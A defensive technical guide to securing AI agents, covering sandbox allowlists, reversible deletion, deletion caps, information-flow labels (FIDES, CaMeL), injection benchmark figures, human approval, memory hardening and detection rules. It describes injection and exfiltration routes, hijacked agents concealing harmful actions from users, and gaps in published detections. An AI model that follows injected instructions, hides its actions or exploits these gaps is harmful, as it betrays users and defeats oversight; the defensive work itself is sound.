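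The restrictions have to cover every tool, including file-reading tools like the one that exposed a key in Microsoft's test of the Claude Code GitHub Action. ASD adds that agents should have no write access to logs.

### What an allowlist still lets through

The sandbox should block all outgoing connections by default, and the owner can then allow the addresses the work requires. This allowlist is weak against an attacker who has an account on an approved service.

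Allowlists usually name domains, and all customers of a large service share its domain. A coding agent needs access to its AI provider and its code host, and an attacker can open an account with either. If OpenAI and GitHub are on the allowlist, a firewall that checks only the domain would allow both SesameOp's use of OpenAI and the transfer to the Mandiant testers' GitHub account.

For the AI provider, a company can narrow the channel by sending the agent's requests through its own gateway:

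- The agent holds no provider key. The gateway adds the company's key and rejects any request that arrives with a different one.
- The gateway allows calls that run the model and blocks calls that store files or conversations, unless the agent needs them.
- The firewall blocks direct connections from the agent's machine to the provider.

Tools that run on the provider's servers must be restricted separately. If the model can open web pages from those servers, the connections never pass through the company's network, so the company's allowlist can't block them. The owner should turn such tools off or, if the provider offers the option, restrict them to named sites.

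For a code host, the company needs a proxy that decrypts the traffic and checks which project each request is for. The proxy should also accept only the agent's own credential. Limiting the agent's token to certain repositories wouldn't alone have stopped Mandiant's testers, because they supplied their own token.

Even then, anyone who can comment on an approved public repository can put text where the agent will read it, and an agent that can post there can publish stolen data. The risk is much lower with private repositories where only employees can write. Domain-name lookups are easy to overlook. If the sandbox blocks web traffic but allows lookups of any name, an agent can send data out inside the names it looks up.

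### Controlling what the agent installs

An agent that installs software can gain new abilities during a task. ASD recommends restricting agents to a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions. The easiest way to enforce this is to host only approved versions on an internal package server and leave public registries off the network allowlist.

Each approved version should be pinned, so that the installer accepts only that version and only with a matching hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Users of the fake Postmark server who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the malicious update until they chose to upgrade.

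MITRE's code-signing mitigation (AML.M0013) blocks software without a valid signature. A signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has altered the file since signing, but an attacker may have compromised the publisher's own release process. AWS released the malicious Amazon Q extension through its normal process, so a signature check would presumably have accepted it.

Delaying updates gives other people time to find such problems. The malicious Amazon Q version was available for six to eight days, so a company that waited seven days might still have installed it, but a 14-day wait would have prevented that. Some package managers can enforce a minimum age for new versions.

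A delay helps only if somebody else inspects the package in the meantime, which is less likely for an obscure one. The delay also holds back security fixes, so urgent ones need a faster route in which a person reads the changes before approving them.

A company that publishes software also has to protect its users from its own agents. A publishing token should cover one package and expire quickly, unlike the broad GitHub token behind the Amazon Q incident. PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, can issue a short-lived token to a named build workflow, so the company doesn't have to store a permanent one. An agent that writes code should not be able to edit that workflow, because anyone who controls the workflow can publish through it.

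### Making deletion reversible

Some harmful deletions will be within the agent's permissions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user. Nobody had attacked the assistant, and it couldn't undo the removal.

With soft deletion, the service hides a deleted item and keeps it recoverable for a set period. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends it as the default for backups, and the same design suits live data. Customer accounts must not be able to permanently erase the hidden items, since an attacker could use those accounts too. The period must also be longer than the owner takes to notice the deletion, or the data will be lost.

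Versioned storage keeps earlier copies when someone overwrites or deletes a file. In Amazon's S3 storage service, an ordinary deletion in a versioned bucket hides the object and leaves its old versions in place. But according to AWS's *DeleteObjects*, a request that names particular versions deletes them permanently. An agent's role should therefore exclude permission to delete versions or to change versioning and expiry settings.

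S3 also has an MFA Delete option. When it is on, a request to delete versioned objects fails unless it includes a valid authentication code, according to AWS's *delete_objects*. The code comes from a device that a person should hold, so the agent can't supply it unless someone has stored the device's secret where the agent can read it.

Backups need stricter rules than live data. In ASD's *Regular backups*, ordinary accounts may not change or delete backups at any of the three maturity levels, and at the highest level they can't even read their own. AWS's *Regular backups* applies the ban on changing or deleting backups to privileged accounts too, except "break glass" accounts kept for emergencies, which an agent should never use. AWS recommends Backup Vault Lock, which prevents early deletion. An administrator with the right permission can remove the lock in governance mode, but nobody can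 remove it in compliance mode once a cooling-off period has passed.

NCSC goes further and suggests that the backup service refuse destructive requests from all customer accounts, including those used by backup software and security scanners. The customer would authorise any exception by a separate route agreed in advance, so an attacker would have to compromise a second system.

To keep the backup usable, NCSC also advises protecting the encryption keys, for example by printing a master key on paper and keeping it in a safe, and arranging a way to reach the backup even if an attacker deletes every company account. The service should raise an alert when anyone tries to carry out a mass deletion, stop the backups or change how long they are kept, even if the attempt fails.

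### How much an attacker could delete

MITRE's mitigation for limiting tool calls (AML.M0036), added in July 2026, also caps retries, parallel tasks and layers of sub-agents. How much a cap limits deletion depends on what it counts.

Suppose a service limits an agent to 20 delete calls a minute, and the company cuts the agent off 15 minutes after the first deletion. If each call deletes one object, the agent can delete at most 20 × 15 = 300 objects. But a single call can often delete many objects. One S3 request can delete up to 1,000, which would raise the maximum loss to 300,000. Deleting a whole storage volume would take only one call.

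The cap therefore has to count objects and run outside the agent's program, where a compromised agent can't change it. If the storage service has no suitable limit, the company can put a small deletion tool in front of it. The tool holds the only credential that can delete, accepts one object name at a time and counts the deletions.

The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

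| Situation | Calculation | Objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| The cap counts objects | 20 × 15 minutes | 300 |
| The cap counts calls of up to 1,000 objects | 20 × 1,000 × 15 minutes | 300,000 |
| Ten hijacked agents each have their own cap | 10 × 20 × 15 minutes | 3,000 |
| The agent's token works for 30 minutes after detection | 20 × 45 minutes | 900 |
| The attacker deletes one object a minute, unnoticed for a week | 1 × 10,080 minutes | 10,080 |

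The 15 minutes is an assumption, and each company should replace it with the time it achieves in a drill. ASD (2026) suggests live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt the agent, which can all shorten that time. A fixed limit, such as 50 deletions per job, restricts the loss from that job even if nobody notices the attack. A daily limit across all agents also covers slow attacks and attackers who start many jobs.

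How much work the company loses depends on how often it takes snapshots, as James L pointed out in *Offline backups in an online world* (2019). With hourly snapshots, each restored object is missing at most an hour of changes, or about half an hour on average if deletions happen at random times. With daily snapshots, those figures rise to 24 and 12 hours. Objects created and deleted between two snapshots are lost completely.

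The loss is larger if the company can't tell which objects the agent changed or deleted and has to restore everything from the last snapshot before the attack. With hourly snapshots, everyone could then lose up to 75 minutes of work, counting the hour before the first deletion and the 15 minutes until the agent stopped.

Snapshots also have to last longer than an attack can go unnoticed. If slow tampering began a week ago, a company that keeps only the latest 24 hourly snapshots has none from before it started. NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of a fixed number. Otherwise, an attacker can trigger a series of corrupted backups that push out the good ones.

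### What the limits cost

ASD advises organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency, and to give an agent more access in stages as they learn how it behaves. The early weeks are therefore the most frustrating, because the agent will often fail at tasks it could do with broader access. Many misconfigurations begin as a quick fix for one of those failures.

| Control | Cost in usefulness | Common misconfiguration |
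|---|---|---|
| Narrow roles | New tasks fail until someone grants the right | Someone grants a broad role "temporarily" and never removes it |
| Short-lived credentials | Long jobs can stop halfway | A permanent key stays in a settings file as a fallback |
| Clean sandboxes | Each run starts more slowly | The team reuses one container for weeks |
| Network allowlist | The agent can't follow an unexpected link in documentation | A wildcard entry covers every customer's storage at a cloud provider |
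| Approved packages | Developers wait for new tools | The team pins a package but not the packages it depends on |
| Deletion caps | Clearing 10,000 files at 20 a minute takes over eight hours | Each retry or sub-agent gets a fresh allowance |
| Soft deletion and locked backups | Storage costs rise, and personal data may stay longer than privacy rules allow | The agent's role can empty the bin or shorten the retention period |

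## Keeping untrusted content from triggering tools

Even a tightly restricted agent needs some tools that an attacker would like to use. For those tools, MITRE recommends restricting calls once untrusted data enters the model's context (AML.M0030). The program around the model can stop running tools automatically or ask the user to confirm each call. How strict to be depends on the harm an action could do, and MITRE suggests the most serious actions might need confirmation every time.

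The simplest way to follow this advice is to have the program set a flag when a tool returns text that an outsider could have written. From then on, the program blocks any call that changes, deletes or sends something, or holds the call until a person approves it.

The flag has to stay set until the agent restarts with an empty context. SafeBreach's calendar attack worked because Gemini's restrictions had lapsed by the victim's next message. Anything the model writes after reading untrusted text also counts as untrusted, since a summary can repeat an injected instruction.

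MITRE's entry doesn't define untrusted data. Treating text as untrusted if anyone outside the company could have written it is safer than judging it by where it is stored. A support ticket, for example, sits in the company's own database, but a customer wrote it. Outsiders can also write the titles of calendar invitations, the names of uploaded files and the comments in downloaded code.

A strict flag blocks a lot of harmless work, because most outside documents contain no attack. Training, filters and validation interrupt the agent less, but each can miss an attack.

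### Training, filters and validation

MITRE's entry on model alignment (AML.M0022) covers training that keeps an agent's actions within its assigned task. Developers can also train a model to ignore injected instructions. This training adds no delay and blocks no harmless documents, but a company that buys its model can do little to improve it. The company can easily weaken its effect by fine-tuning, which MITRE warns can remove what a model learned earlier. Anyone who adapts a model to their own data should therefore repeat the injection tests afterwards.

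Some guardrails (AML.M0020) follow fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden patterns, and others use a classifier or a second language model as a judge. They can inspect tool results before the model reads them, tool calls before the program runs them, or both.

Safeguards vary a lot in quality. Anthropic tested browser safeguards for Claude Opus 4.5 against an attacker given 100 attempts per environment. Attacks on the model alone succeeded 8.0% of the time. The old safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. A supplier's statement that its product "has guardrails" is therefore of little use without figures for how well they work.

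Figures from a fixed set of attacks can also mislead. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that attackers who adapted their methods have easily got past defences that no attack had beaten in earlier tests.

Validation (AML.M0033) checks the inputs and outputs of tools against a required format, and MITRE says it should happen outside the agent. A validator for a refund tool, for instance, could accept only the current customer's order numbers and amounts no higher than the original price, without having to detect an attack.

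A format check can't stop a harmful call that is valid, such as a request to delete a real file that is correctly named. To tell that call from a legitimate one, the program needs information about what led the agent to make it.

### Following one document through the labels

Information-flow control keeps that record. Security researchers developed it decades before language models, and the 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes how recent defences apply it to agents. The survey's main point is that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, even if nothing in the action itself looks wrong.

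*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

When the program combines two pieces of data, the result is labeled untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and a supplier may read one file, and Ana, Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ana and Ben may read a summary of the two.

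Suppose Ana asks an assistant to read a harmless delivery schedule from a supplier, send Ben a summary, and add any new delivery date to her calendar.

| Step | Data or call | Label | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's request | Trusted | Adds it to the context |
| 2 | Call to read the schedule | Trusted, because only Ana's request led to it | Runs the call |
| 3 | Text of the schedule | Untrusted; Ana, Ben and the supplier may read it | Stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name |
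| 4 | Summary of the schedule | Untrusted; same readers | Gets it from a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores it in a second variable |
| 5 | Message to Ben | Tool and recipient trusted, message text untrusted | Checks that Ben may read the text, then sends it |
| 6 | Whether there is a new date, answered only by yes or no | Untrusted, but too short to carry an instruction | Shows the answer to the main model |
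| 7 | Calendar entry | Depends on the yes-or-no answer; date untrusted | Creates the entry if the policy accepts such answers |

The main model never reads the schedule, so nothing in it can persuade that model to call a different tool.

Now suppose the main model reads the whole schedule at step 3. The context becomes untrusted, and so does every call the model makes afterwards. For actions with serious consequences, Costa and colleagues' policy requires that

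label of the tool call ⊔ labels of all its arguments = trusted,

where ⊔ means taking the stricter label. A call to delete Ana's files would fail this check, and the program would block it without anyone having to recognise an injected instruction. But the message to Ben would fail too, although the schedule contained nothing harmful.

The policy at step 5 is looser because it allows untrusted message text, so the supplier could still influence what Ben reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. A policy could require trusted text as well, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of outside documents.

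### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The task figures are averages that weight the four environments equally.

| Set-up | Successful injections | User tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
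| No protection | 152 | 84% |
| Whole context labelled, calls checked | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with its checks turned off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with its checks turned on | 0 | 50% |

The second row is close to the strict flag, so it roughly indicates the effect of following MITRE's advice in its simplest form. On this benchmark, the agent lost half its usefulness. FIDES recovers some of that loss, and the paper's headline figure of 8% more tasks compares FIDES with this row. FIDES still scores about 34 percentage points lower than the agent with no protection.

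The third row shows that hiding text in variables isn't enough if the model is allowed to open them at any time. Without checks, FIDES did no better than a simple filter that removed tools the task didn't need and let through 20 injections.

FIDES with checks completed 59% of office tasks, down from 75%, but only 52.5% of banking tasks, down from 98.8%. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the labels block. Other failures came from GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%, so a current model would probably lose fewer tasks than the table suggests.

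The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's injections used it, but a real company has no list of the injections its agent will face. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's subject line. No policy stopped it, because the labels treated amounts as trusted. But anyone who sends a payment chooses the amount, so a real attacker might have triggered the change.

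The design also assumes that the agent's configuration and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so other controls have to handle tool poisoning and edited instruction files. Because it tracks only direct data flows, someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn a little about the data behind those choices.

Within those limits, information-flow control has an advantage over filters. The test used one fixed style of attack, but rewording the attack shouldn't help, because the check depends on the text's label, not its wording.

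### CaMeL and agents that call other agents

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. A privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and environment, and writes the plan as a Python program. A quarantined model without tools handles outside text. An interpreter then runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs but can't add new branches.

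This works for a request such as "summarise these notes and email them to Sam", but not for "work through the checklist in this file", because the plan would have to come from the file.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues for combining it with a sandbox. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send out secrets in an ordinary-looking message, but CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from. CaMeL's weak point is its programming language, because even a restricted form of Python makes it hard to prove before a program runs that it can't leak information.

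CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that its protection can fail when one agent calls another. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

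The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly handled the planted text as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it read the planted instruction as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

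Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the labels are kept when one agent hands over to another. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

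The benchmark attacks behind the 0.2% figure weren't aimed at this gap, which the researchers' own attack exploited. Their experiments also used no policies on what data a permitted call may contain. The results therefore show whether an attacker can change the plan, but provide little evidence about leaks within an approved plan.

A company with several agents should check whether its labels are preserved when one agent passes text to another. If they aren't, the receiving agent should treat the whole message as untrusted.

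### Injection success rates in 2026

Most agents in use have neither FIDES nor CaMeL, so their safety depends heavily on the model and its filters. Dziemian and colleagues describe a large public competition to test models, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

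The models date from 2025. Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation in advance and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, but they had only one turn to do it. Some attack strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which suggests that switching to another supplier's model is a limited defence.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5 has newer figures from a follow-up to the competition with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, some of them meant to destroy data. The table gives the chance that at least one attack works within the stated number of attempts.

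| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran these tests itself and has an interest in the ranking. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, so the table shows how the models handle known methods.

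Anthropic also tested its own models against attackers that refine their attempts. The next table shows the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
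| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

For coding and screen use, the safeguards are filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For browsing, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack then has to get past checks on both tool results and tool calls, which may explain the better result for browsing.

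A low attack success rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test but 29.7% in the browser test. An owner should look for figures from the setting where the agent will work.

The Decoder reported the zero for browsing under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result covers 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software with its strongest safeguards on, and people who run the model in other software don't automatically get those safeguards. The same article also cites OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

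Comparing suppliers is even harder. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic's covered four settings. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connected services, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Without a published figure, a buyer has nothing to check, though its absence doesn't mean the model is weak.

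### Human approval

A person can catch a harmful tool call that the model and filters let through. MITRE's mitigation (AML.M0029) requires someone to approve an agent's action before it happens, with more oversight for actions with more serious consequences. Minor, repetitive tasks may need very little oversight. For systems where a mistake could have severe consequences, MITRE suggests approval from several people in different organisations.

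Most companies can base the list of actions that need approval on the inventory of what the agent's tools could destroy. The list should include permanent deletions, changes to backups or retention periods, edits to the agent's own instructions, and sending data to a new recipient. Labeling data as trusted or untrusted can shorten the list, because the program can run calls that depend only on trusted data and ask a person about the rest instead of blocking them.

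The approver has to see what will actually happen. The request should show:

- the tool, the account it will use and the exact arguments
- how many items the call will change or delete, with any wildcard already expanded into names
- whether the company can undo the action, and how long that would take
- what the user originally asked for
- which outside documents or messages the agent has read

The program should build this display from the tool call itself. If the model writes the description, an attacker who controls the model also controls what the approver reads. After approval, the program should run exactly the call it displayed and ask again if anything changes, including the list of files.

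Dziemian and colleagues' competition gives some evidence that hijacked models can mislead people. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asked whether any urgent emails had arrived, and the injected text made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The agents wrote these replies after acting, but a model that can hide a completed action can probably also misdescribe one that awaits approval.

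Tool logs would show what the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complex for people to check effectively. This is another reason to show the approver one short, accurate request.

Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead to confirmation fatigue, where people approve requests without reading them, and leave room for social engineering. They don't measure the effect, which will vary with the number of requests and how often one is dangerous. A company can measure it among its own staff by occasionally adding a fake request that the approver should refuse, and counting how many are approved. The fake requests should target dummy data so that mistakes do no harm. This test shows whether approvers are reading the requests, which an approval rate close to 100% on real requests can't show because those requests may all be safe.

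If approvers accept many fake requests, the company should ask them for fewer approvals. Reminders to be careful are less likely to help someone who faces fifty nearly identical prompts a day. MITRE allows a separate audit agent to assist the approver as long as a person makes the final decision. The audit agent should see the tool call and its labels but not the untrusted text, which could deceive it too.

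### Memory hardening

An injected instruction can survive all these checks if the agent saves it, as happened in the OpenClaw exercise. If the program saves the text without its label, the next session starts with an untrusted instruction in a context that appears to contain no untrusted content.

MITRE's mitigation for this, memory hardening (AML.M0031), starts by restricting who can write to memory. The program should authenticate each change and limit it to the right user, agent and session. That way, a support agent working on one customer's ticket couldn't add a note that appears in another customer's conversation.

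Each entry should also record its source. An entry such as "Prefers short answers" deserves more weight if the user typed it than if it came from a web page. When the program loads an entry that came from an outside source, it should treat the context as untrusted again, as if the agent had reopened that source.

Agents complicate this when they summarise. A note that draws on both the user's messages and a supplier's email has to take the stricter label, and after a few weeks of such notes almost everything in memory may be untrusted. One way to avoid this is to keep two stores. The first holds the user's standing preferences, which only the user can change, through a settings page. The second holds the agent's own notes, which are allowed to inform an answer but not to authorise a tool call.

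MITRE also recommends limiting the size of memory and how often it changes, setting how long entries last, and keeping a history that includes known good versions. The owner can then quarantine a suspicious entry or restore an earlier version. Someone must have checked a version for it to be known good, because an automatic copy made after the attack also contains the attacker's text. Restoring an old version also removes legitimate notes made since then. If the source of each entry is recorded, the owner can instead delete only what came from the malicious page.

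Monitoring should look for unusually frequent changes and for repeated updates that the agent wrote itself. MITRE says guardrails don't replace any of these controls. If a filter misses an injected line when it arrives, memory hardening gives the owner a later chance to find and remove it.

### How to judge a test

MITRE's guidance on red-team exercises (AML.M0035) advises running destructive tests in isolated environments and agreeing in advance what counts as success and when to stop. For an agent with tools that delete data, that means using a disposable copy of the system with dummy files, fake credentials and no connection to production. Testers should rebuild this copy between trials, because an instruction left in the agent's memory by one trial could affect the next.

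Testers should judge success by checking whether the dummy files still exist, because the agent's own report may be wrong. Recording blocked calls also helps, because a model that tried to delete a file failed the test even if the permissions stopped it. Some trials should use harmless documents to measure how much ordinary work the defences prevent.

Suppose the testers run 300 trials and no attack succeeds. If each trial is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

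p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. The test is therefore consistent with a true rate of almost 1%, which is less comforting than it sounds. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at 1% each has a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of succeeding at least once.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five trials of one earlier attack against agents with CaMeL, and none succeeded. By the same formula, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 45%. Their argument that CaMeL stops this attack is based on CaMeL's design, and five trials are too few to add much support.

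At the other extreme, Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 injection attempts. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, but he advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

He is right to distrust the small number, because the formula assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who adapts learns from each failure and concentrates on whatever comes closest to working, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. Once they find an attack that works reliably, they can reuse it on every similar agent, and a bound calculated from 300 old attacks doesn't apply to the new one.

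Attempts aren't independent in the published tests either. In Anthropic's screen test without safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15. All the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of the 200 attempts worked, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance, attempts would have succeeded in about nine scenarios.

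Clustering can also make repeated attempts less effective than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, and the rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Some scenarios were probably very hard to break even with many attempts, while others took only a few.

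For this reason, counting scenarios is safer than counting attempts. In Anthropic's browser test, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded with safeguards on, which would give an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate. But those attempts covered only 129 scenarios, and counting scenarios raises the bound to about 2.3%. Even this bound applies only to new scenarios of the same kind and to an attacker who gets ten attempts at each.

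A useful report therefore covers how many different scenarios the testers broke, how well their best attack worked, whether they knew which defences were in place, and whether they could change their attacks after each failure. If they had neither that knowledge nor the chance to adapt, the test mainly shows that the agent resists published attacks.

MITRE advises turning successful attacks into regression tests and repeating red-team exercises whenever the system changes. A new model, filter or tool makes it a different system, so trials run before the change no longer count towards the 300.

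## Detecting, containing and recovering from a compromise

Even if fewer than 1% of injection attempts succeed, some will get through, so an agent's owner has to be able to notice an attack, stop it and undo the damage. That depends on records the owner began keeping before the attack, as Saul (2025) warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*. Saul runs the AWS team that helps customers during security incidents, and he finds that customers lack prompt logs and traces of their agents' decisions.

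### What to log

MITRE's logging mitigation (AML.M0024) covers the model's inputs and outputs, installation commands, and the agent's intermediate steps, data access, tool use and identity. It omits network destinations, configuration changes and advice on where to keep the logs. The table adds what an investigator would need for the attacks described so far.

| What to record | Details | What it helps to establish |
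|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent, its model and version, the user or schedule that started the run, and the account each tool used | Whose permissions the attacker had |
| Source of each input | The address or file, its author if known, and the text itself | What brought in the attack, and which other agents read it |
| Tool calls | The tool, exact arguments, result and any approval | What the agent did |
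| Changes to configuration and memory | The old and new versions, the time, and the program that made the change | What will survive a restart |
| Network destinations | The program, the full address where a proxy can see it, and the amount of data sent | Where commands came from and where data went |

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written by an industry coalition, also recommends a session or trace number that links entries from different systems. Without one, an investigator who finds a deletion at 02:30 may have to guess which of a dozen runs caused it. CoSAI also advises keeping the model's raw output, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and replaying the prompt later may not show what happened.

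These logs will contain customers' messages and sometimes passwords. Privacy settings that keep little of this text leave investigators with less evidence, and Microsoft advises companies to settle that conflict before an incident. One way to do this is to keep the full text briefly in a store that few people can open, and to keep tool names, addresses and file hashes for much longer.

Logs need to last longer than the company's average time to detect an attack, which is the minimum Saul suggests checking for. If the company kept logs only that long, it would lose the record of how an attack began whenever detection took longer than average. SesameOp's operators had been in their victim's network for several months, so 30 days of logs would not have shown how they got in.

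### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

An agent with a shell can edit any log file that its account can write to, and so can an attacker who controls it. The program around the model should therefore send each log entry to a store under a different account. The store should accept new entries from the agent's machine but refuse its requests to change or delete old ones.

This protects only what the store has already received. An attacker who controls the machine can stop the program from sending entries or make it send false ones. The owner should set an alert for an agent that is running but has stopped logging, and compare its log with records from other systems, such as the cloud provider, the code host and the network proxy. Those records also cover the use of a stolen key from another computer, which the agent's log can't.

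Asking the agent what it did may produce useful leads, but its answer is poor evidence. The model generates the answer from its context, which may include the attacker's instructions to hide what it did. Hijacked agents in the public injection competition hid harmful actions from their users. An agent's explanation can also be wrong without an attacker, as The Verge warned about PocketOS. A log of the model's reasoning has similar limits, though it can help an investigator find the text that influenced the model.

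### Signals for each pattern

Regular requests to one address are weak evidence that an agent is repeatedly fetching an attacker's instructions (AML.T0108), because ordinary scheduled jobs make them too. A tool call is stronger evidence if neither the user's request nor the job's description explains it. If the instructions are on an approved site such as GitHub, the log has to include the project and page, because the domain alone will look normal.

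The security company Elastic publishes detection rules for its own software. One of these rules, *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*, flags AI tools that contact unfamiliar sites. Elastic advises analysts to find out which plugin or tool server made the connection. It tags the rule for macOS only, so a company whose agents run on Linux or Windows would need its own version.

An unexplained edit to a startup or memory file suggests that an attacker is trying to persist (AML.T0080 and AML.T0081). Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025) covers the files that determine which tool servers an AI product loads, and Elastic expects moderate noise from it. The rule detects changes by programs that don't normally edit these files, so it may miss a compromised agent that routinely edits its own settings. To cover that case, the owner can compare each changed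 file with an approved copy.

Agents can also persist through files that have nothing to do with AI. Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* flags an AI tool's changes to shell startup files as a sign of persistence, because the commands in those files run whenever someone opens a terminal. The rule also flags AI tools that open stored keys and passwords, but on Linux it can detect only file creation, so it would miss an agent that reads an existing key on a build machine.

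For data destruction (AML.T0101), the main signal is a burst of deletions. The storage or database service should count the deleted objects, as it would for a deletion cap. The alert threshold should reflect each agent's normal work, since fifty deletions may be routine for an agent that clears old test files but alarming for one that answers email. Shortening a retention period or deleting an encryption key can destroy data without raising the count much, so each of those actions needs its own alert.

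When malware uses an AI service (AML.T0096 and AML.T0114), the best clue is traffic to the service from a program that has no reason to contact it. SesameOp shows how hard it is to write a rule that detects such traffic.

### Published detections for SesameOp

Microsoft lists one Defender alert for behaviour linked to SesameOp, in addition to its search for programs that contact OpenAI. Splunk's *SesameOp* lists six detections for users of Splunk's log-analysis software. Splunk classes five of them as anomalies, meaning they flag unusual events rather than known attacker behaviour. Elastic maps its broader rule for AI traffic to AML.T0096. The table compares Microsoft's alert with the Splunk and Elastic rules that look for AI traffic.

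| Detection | What triggers it | Stated causes of misleading alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender alert | A possible case of the library-loading method that SesameOp used | Other, unrelated threats |
| Splunk's *Windows AI Platform DNS Query* | Python, PowerShell or one of two other Windows programs looks up a Hugging Face address | Automation by researchers, engineers and administrators |
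| Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* (2025) | A scripting tool, or an unsigned program in certain folders, looks up one of more than 100 AI addresses | Trusted applications that the company expects to run |

The Splunk rule would not have caught SesameOp's traffic, because it doesn't include OpenAI's address. It is better suited to LAMEHUG, which used Hugging Face. Splunk's other five detections would probably be more useful against SesameOp, because they look for suspicious files and programs or for traces of the loading method.

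Elastic's rule includes OpenAI but excludes programs in the Program Files folders, where Visual Studio's utilities are normally installed. It might therefore have missed SesameOp, which ran inside one of those utilities. The rule also lists Copilot's chat page but not Grok's, although Check Point's test malware worked with both.

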